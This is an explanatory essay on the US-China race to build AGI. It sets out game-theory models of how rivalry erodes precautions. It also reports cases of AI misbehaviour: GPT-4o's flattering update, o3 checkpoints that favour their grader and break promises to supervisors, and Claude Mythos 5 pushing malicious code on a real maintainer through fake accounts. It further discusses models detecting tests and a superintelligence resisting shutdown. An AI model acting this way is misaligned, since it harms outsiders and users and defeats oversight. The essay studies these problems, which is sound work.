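# International competition for artificial general intelligence and the incentive to build a poor-quality system quickly

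## What the race is and what a poor-quality system means here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent people. Several American and Chinese companies are trying to build it, and the governments of both countries treat leadership in AI as a source of national power. A developer that expects a large reward for finishing first has a reason to spend less time on testing and safety research. Its makers may therefore understand the winning system poorly, and the system may serve people badly even if it does well on the measures that decide the race.

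Researchers have never agreed on where AGI begins. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions of AGI and related ideas. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the threshold at the level of the most competent humans. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set it at the level of a well-educated adult and propose to measure it with the batteries of tests psychologists give people, on a scale where 100% means AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, which would make people a poor standard for measuring AGI.

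The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has the most convenient definition of AGI for studying a race. It defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. States and companies compete for that ability, and a system could have it while remaining weak at other things. Even so, it is unclear what counts as reaching AGI. A few writers hold that it already exists, as Rendall and colleagues note, while many others expect it within a decade.

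Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It could follow AGI quickly if AI systems help to build successors that are better at AI research, and those successors do the same. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

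How much it matters to be first depends on whether states are racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a state might benefit from spreading AGI through its economy even if another state built it first. They regard superintelligence as the clearest case in which the first developer might gain a decisive military advantage.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or the people it affects want. It can arise in training, for example, because developers reward a system for scoring well on a measure that only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to score well. Precautions are the testing, safety research, security and delay that make a harmful outcome less likely. The safety cost, which researchers often call the alignment tax, is the time, money or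 performance that a developer gives up for these precautions.

A company that finishes a model in March and tests it until June loses three months of sales, and a rival may release something better in May. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a tax on capability because checks and staged releases reduce risk but slow progress. The tax is not always high, since some precautions also make a product more reliable, and customers will pay for that.

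### Two senses of poor quality

In a race, a poor-quality system performs well enough to win but is unreliable, poorly tested or indifferent to human welfare. The first two are product faults, while indifference is a rather different problem.

A faulty product can harm its user, as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine or a coding agent deletes a customer's files. The person harmed is often the paying customer, who can complain, sue or switch to a competitor. Once the fault is visible, competition can help, because customers move to a more reliable product.

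An indifferent system may do everything its user asks, and do it very well, but its goals leave out the people it affects. Rendall and colleagues stress that such a system need not be malicious to do harm. They borrow a comparison from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which the manager of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants. A superintelligence could similarly harm people by using up resources they need. The makers' own wishes can also cause the problem. States and leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their interests, so a system could obey its owner perfectly and still disregard everyone else's interests.

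The indifferent system is the more serious worry, partly because greater ability increases the harm it does, whereas greater ability often fixes a faulty product. An indifferent system can also score very well on benchmarks and sell very well, since both mostly reflect what a system can do. Tests of its goals may mislead too, because current frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

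A superintelligence would also be harder to correct than a faulty product, which a customer can switch off. It would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown, because being shut down would thwart almost any aim it might have. Rendall and colleagues think that it could spread copies of itself or talk people out of shutting it down. The loss would extend beyond the customer and the developer. Roussel and colleagues class an uncontrolled superintelligence as a public cost, one that threatens both the developer and its rival and may exceed anything the winner stood to gain.

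The indifferent system is not necessarily the more likely problem. Faulty AI products are already common, and nobody has built a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found no basis for extreme confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The case for worrying about the indifferent system first rests on how large and permanent the loss could be.

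The two problems can also occur in one system. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly broke their constraints to obtain reward. A coding agent that tampers with a test to get a passing mark gives its user bad code and also pursues something its makers did not want.

### The race as a game

A race is a competition in which being first is worth much more than being second, so each competitor has a reason to hurry. This extra value is called the first-mover advantage. For AGI, it might include influence over technical standards, new markets and military strength.

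Abraham and colleagues use a simple model of a race between two countries. Each country decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI carefully or to hurry by shifting resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one hurries, it is more likely to win. If either hurries, both suffer a shared loss, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, misuse of the technology or a conflict between great powers.

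In an invented example, first place is worth 10 and second place is worth 2. A careful country facing a hurried rival has a one in four chance of being first. If either country hurries, both lose 1. Two careful countries have even chances, so each expects 6, the average of 10 and 2. A country that hurries alone expects 7, which is three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2, minus 1. Its careful rival expects 3. If both hurry, their chances are even again but each loses 1, so each expects 5. The table lists Country 1's payoff first in each cell.

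| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 hurries** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by hurrying whatever Country 2 does. If Country 2 takes care, Country 1 gets 7 by hurrying instead of 6, and if Country 2 hurries, it gets 5 instead of 3. Country 2 is in the same position, so both hurry and get 5, although both would have preferred the 6 that came with mutual care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950.

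Mutual haste is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. A country that slowed down alone would see its payoff fall from 5 to 3. If both countries took care, either could raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by rushing, so mutual care is not an equilibrium.

If the shared cost rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, two careful countries still expect 6 each, because neither has triggered the cost. A country that hurries alone now expects 5, and its careful rival expects 1. If both hurry, each expects 3. A country now does best to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but still does best to hurry if it expects its rival to hurry. Mutual care and mutual haste are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and game theorists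 often call it a stag hunt.

The switch depends on whether hurrying against a careful rival has a higher payoff than mutual care. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) contains a simple version of this switch. Mutual cooperation has a payoff of 3, mutual defection 1, and cooperating alone 0. The players have a coordination game if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is below 3, and a prisoner's dilemma if it is above 3.

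In the RAND model, let A be the value of first place, B the value of second, x a careful country's chance of beating a hurried one, and c the shared cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is smaller. With the numbers above, a country that hurries alone raises its chance of winning by 0.25. First place is worth 8 more than second, so hurrying alone is worth 2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is 1 and a coordination game when it is 3.

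Hurrying alone can stop being worthwhile even if the danger doesn't increase. If the cost stays at 1 but second place is worth 7, the gain from hurrying alone falls to 0.75, less than the cost. The same happens if hurrying does little to improve a country's chances.

A coordination game can still end in a race. With a shared loss of 3, a country does best to be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two in three. The payoffs also reflect what governments believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. The model is also simplified to only two speeds, whereas an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman lets each competitor choose how much precaution to take. Analysts disagree about which game fits the real competition. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the coordination game fits because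 decision-makers already take the chance of disaster seriously enough.

### Who is competing

As of December 2026, the frontier is largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other American companies, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, also build models. China's effort is spread across more companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens with competitive models, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Even the food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips.

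The Chinese companies are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

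The best systems now work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also do a growing share of the engineering for new AI systems.

The American and Chinese governments have joined the competition. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House made national leadership a theme of its AI action plan in July 2025, and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, though analysts dispute whether it is racing towards AGI in particular.

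Companies within the same country also race each other. Abraham and colleagues report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Gul thinks Chinese developers compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals.

Each of these contests speeds up the other. A company that hurries to beat a domestic rival also advances its country's frontier, which the rival government sees as a national challenge. When Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited it to argue that a unilateral American halt would give China an enormous advantage. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that by July 2026 Chinese advances had increased the pressure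 on American companies and brought American AI policy to a point of decision.

The national contest also puts pressure on companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals, which would benefit Meta. The RAND model omits this interaction because it assumes that governments choose the pace and companies follow.

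## Why a hurried system may neglect human welfare

A developer that runs short of time before a release has to leave out some work, and the easiest to leave out is work that nobody will miss at release. Capability is hard to skimp on because benchmarks give a score within hours, customers compare new models within days, and sales figures soon follow. A system's regard for the people it affects has no comparable score, so a developer can neglect it without an immediate penalty.

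A model's regard for people is also harder to test than its abilities. Researchers can confirm an ability by seeing the model succeed, but to test for misalignment they must find out whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, considers this a significantly harder scientific problem and describes the existing tests as nascent.

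Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who read 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing a case, and they would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the public has ten million conversations a day with the model, about a thousand of them will contain dangerous advice. The developer would have to pay for the extra reading before the release, but the harm comes afterwards and falls mostly on other people.

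More reading also helps little if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, but that takes time as well.

Developers train a model to score well on the same measures they use to evaluate it, so anything those measures omit can get worse while the scores improve. A developer that cares a good deal about human welfare may still let this happen, because the disadvantages of delay are obvious and nobody has measured the harm. A developer in a hurry may not know how much precaution it has given up.

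### The update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger.

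OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

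An invented example shows how changing the weights of two training signals can teach a model to flatter users. A man tells the model that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell homemade candles. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for 20%, the candid answer has the higher total, 7.2 to 6.6. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer has the higher total, 7.2 to 6.4. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company chose that.

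OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. Results from its automated tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the small number of customers who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Its launch process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance.

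OpenAI asks experienced staff to spend time with each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experts were uneasy. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

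The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The customers in the A/B test were poor judges of this fault because flattery is pleasant. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, and the candle seller may feel differently about it a year later. Customers who enjoy the fault are also less likely to leave for a rival's product.

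Even so, the public release exposed in about three days what the tests had missed. A company could reasonably argue that quickly releasing and withdrawing a system is a form of testing. This works if the fault appears early and the company can still withdraw the system, but both conditions might fail with a superintelligence.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it cannot measure them reliably. It also began adding tests for flattery to its launch process and planned optional early trials for some updates. These steps add work before a release, so a company under heavy pressure would be tempted to skip them.

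### How training can teach a model to please its grader

The model in the flattering update learned to please users, but a model can also learn to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. Researchers call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model tries to work out what the grader will reward and does that, whether or not its developers or users want it. If the grader happens to reward what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that shares their aims, so training has no way to penalise the reward-seeking.

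Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for misalignment, devised a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences over those of OpenAI's leaders (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader liked one style of code and that OpenAI's leaders liked the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style much more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader's preference.

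The researchers could have described the grader's taste in the prompt, but a capable model might have recognised that as a test. They checked their method on three models, each trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method generally identified whom each model was trained to please, but was less reliable for the one trained to please users.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. The model's behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The size of the increase varied between tests, with a clear rise on short programming problems, for example, but mixed results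 on a set of longer exercises.

In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested honesty instead of coding style. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the opposite. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

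| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint usually kept its word if it believed honesty would score well, and usually broke it otherwise. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The invented documents discussed honesty so much that they probably made the models more honest overall, so the gap between the two cases is more informative than any single percentage. Customers never used these checkpoints, and the results do not show how o3 behaved after safety training.

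Developers often deal with unwanted habits by training a model in a wider range of situations. That may not remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker can do well in the new situations too. The wider training may even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors checked the framework on real training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model.

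If all 1,000 rounds of a training run use the same task, a trick that suits only that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can earn a reward only ten times, but guessing what the grader will reward can still earn one in every round. Developers vary training to make models more capable, and this could increase reward-seeking as a side effect.

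The effect does not seem to grow in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it cannot overturn the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to generalise from o3 alone. Højmark and colleagues' results also vary widely between models. Training a model to cheat on tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

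This kind of testing is slow and expensive. To compare coding styles, the researchers trained 36 altered copies of each o3 checkpoint, 144 models in all. A company that wants to release a model next week is unlikely to do anything similar, and a reward-seeker would probably do well on the cheaper tests.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

In a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute chose these conditions to learn what models could do, including in the hands of an attacker. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.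 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have made a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They recreated the situation in a simulator with no internet access and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

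After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25, although information about harm to a person had made no difference. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that followed instructions fairly well but gave little weight to people the instructions left out.

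Other models had the same inconsistency. Six of the seven that the researchers compared, including models from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model.

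Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 argued that the 2026 date on its computer proved the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, but they had little information about that training and describe their evidence as indirect.

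The quickest way to check a model's values is to ask it questions, but Mythos 5 could answer correctly about an attack and then carry it out. A developer would have had to watch it work through a long, difficult task to find the problem. Automated monitoring might not have helped much. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

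In a larger study of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but its behaviour is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The other six models tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs or fewer. Among Anthropic's later models, the rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

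Those later models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. Either explanation would produce the same scores, and a developer eager to release has a reason to credit the training.

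### Whether AI can do the safety work itself

Some people reply that haste will soon do little harm because AI systems will do safety research much faster than people can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If the same approach works on the largest models, it could make known failures much easier to fix, and even a hurried developer would then have little reason to ignore them.

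However, the agents could measure their progress, whereas safety researchers often have to choose between ideas before anyone can measure the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgment by asking models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

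With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points in either direction. The original 60% is modest evidence of skill, and a score slightly under 50% would not prove that a model does worse than chance. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by luck. The experts could also be wrong about some of the proposals, since their labels are opinions about research. Still, the newer models are better at most other things, and the rerun gives no sign that this general progress has improved this kind of judgment.

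Automated research is therefore most useful for failures that developers already know how to measure. Before April 2025, OpenAI's launch process did not measure flattery, so agents trying to improve scores on its tests would have had no reason to address it. Agents could help by inventing new tests, but people would still have to judge which tests were worth having.

Developers who use AI agents for safety research would also have to check the agents' work. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader optimizes for what looks correct. If such a model did safety research, it could produce convincing results that are wrong. Checking them properly takes human time, which is scarce in a race. AI also speeds up capabilities research, and may speed it up more than safety research if capability is easier to measure than safety.

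### How much of this is due to haste

None of these cases by itself shows that competition was the cause. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions neither a rival nor a deadline, and a company without competitors could also have relied too much on its users' approval. The o3 checkpoints came from a run that deliberately left out safety training. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic would have trained Mythos 5 differently with more time. A case where a developer shortened testing because a rival was close would be more direct evidence.

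It is also unclear how much extra time would have helped. More time probably would have helped with GPT-4o, because some testers already had doubts and a few more weeks of conversation might have shown them what was wrong. Reward-seeking and motivated reasoning are harder to fix, and if nobody knows how to remove them, a developer that takes longer might still release the same model.

A delay could still give researchers time to understand a problem before a developer releases the next model. AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5 in October 2026, almost three months after the incident, and Anthropic had already released newer models by then.

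## How rivalry lowers precautions: the basic models

Players in the RAND game could choose only care or haste, but a real developer can cut its precautions a little at a time. Whether a small cut benefits a developer depends on how close the rivals are, how badly each wants to avoid losing, and what each knows about the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model with these features. Later researchers have extended it and disputed some of its conclusions.

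### A race in which each team sets its own precautions

In the 2013 model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team builds an AI.

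A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity in this sense, even if it does not hate its rival.

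μ reflects how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Taking complete precautions lowers a team's score by one point. If there are two teams and μ is 10, their capabilities differ by more than one point about four times in five, so skipping precautions seldom changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, capability hardly matters and the less careful team nearly always wins.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team reduces its precautions to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to reduce its own precautions in response.

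The cuts stop when both teams have reached 0.5. A team that went on to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. Both teams are now worse off than when they started, since each has an expected payoff of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to one half.

The general result comes from comparing the gains and losses from one small cut in precautions. If every team takes precautions s and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε, the cut changes the winner only if that team was behind its best rival by less than ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ. The team then expects s from winning instead of s(1 − e) from the rival winning, a gain of se. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore εse/μ.

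The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In those cases its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

This holds when μ is below en. If μ is larger, a team doesn't gain overall by cutting precautions, even when every team takes complete precautions, so s stays at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, which is 1 − μ/(en) in the first case and zero in the second.

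The number of teams affects only the harm a team expects from cutting its own precautions. A team in a field of five wins one time in five, so its carelessness usually does no harm, and it has little reason to take precautions with an AI that it will probably never finish. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect in a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be disastrous.

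In the 2013 model, the most capable team wins the race even when teams cut their precautions. All the teams cut them by the same amount, so the order of their scores does not change. The cuts make the winner's AI more dangerous without helping any team win.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues then assume that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win, so cutting precautions would mostly endanger a victory it would probably have had anyway. A weak team rarely wins, so it has less to lose by cutting them. In equilibrium, a team with capability x takes precautions of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The strongest team still has the highest score.

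The most capable of n teams has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1). When μ is below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). For larger μ, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

If every team knows every team's capability, only the leader and its closest rival matter. Let Δ be the capability gap between them. To overtake a leader with precautions s, the rival has to lower its own precautions below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is also below s − Δ. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to try to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that s can be as high as Δ/e. The leader takes precautions at that level, or complete precautions if the gap is larger than e.

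A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore takes precautions of 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. If the top two teams are exactly level, neither takes any. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is no greater than e. When μ is greater than e, some gaps are wider than complete precautions require, and (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) must be added to the formula.

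The table applies these formulas to four races.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. If the teams know nothing, each wins a fifth of the time instead of half, so it cares less about the safety of its own AI. If they know everything, the leader's average lead falls from a third to a sixth, so a rival is usually close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, the best of five is more capable on average than the best of two, but it takes much weaker precautions, x/5 instead of x/2.

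More teams can reduce the risk of disaster when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ (the importance of capability) at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Halving enmity, as in the third row, halves what a team gains by overtaking its rival. This is just enough to stop teams that know nothing from making even the first cut in precautions, so the risk disappears. If all capabilities are public, the leading team takes twice the precautions for a given lead, and complete precautions if its lead is above 0.5. The improvement is smaller when each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team still has little to lose by cutting precautions.

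Capability matters twice as much in the last row as in the first. Skimping on safety is less likely to change the winner, so the risk falls in every column. It falls further when capabilities are private, because a dangerous winner then appears only if every team is weak, which soon becomes rare as μ grows. When capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities are enough to produce a dangerous winner.

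In all four races the teams are safest when they know nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. A team that cannot tell whether it is weak or level with a rival has no special reason to take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, since organisations knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know much more, because they can test each other's released systems. In the model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but that result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), makes its advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

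### When a laggard gambles

In the 2013 model, a team that is behind never wins in equilibrium and cannot wait for a safer way to build its AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a laggard win or wait for a safer version. Two states learn about a risky technology over time, and in each period a state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race. A version at the limit of a state's knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, whereas an older version is safer because the state has had time to understand it.

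Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, with some chance of moving up a level after every period. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. The most interesting situation is a race between a leader at the second level and a laggard at the first. The laggard can wait and hope to catch up, or deploy the only version it has, which it barely understands.

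According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard does not use the risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. A highly hostile laggard uses it while still behind, provided it is close enough to have a real chance of winning.

An invented example with a single decision illustrates the reasoning. If the laggard waits, the leader wins safely. If the laggard rushes, there is a 10% chance of disaster, a 10% chance that the laggard wins and an 80% chance that the leader wins. Stafford and colleagues value victory at 0, disaster at −1 and defeat at −e, where e is enmity. The laggard waits when enmity is 0.4, because waiting is worth −0.4 and rushing −0.42, but rushes when enmity is 0.8, because waiting is worth −0.8 and rushing −0.74.

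In general, if d is the chance of disaster and w the chance of winning, this laggard gambles when its enmity e is greater than d/(d + w). If the rushed version had only a 2% chance of winning, the threshold would rise to 0.83, and even a laggard with an enmity of 0.8 would wait. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner so far behind that cheating would not help. A runner slightly further ahead might win by cheating, and so is more tempted to try.

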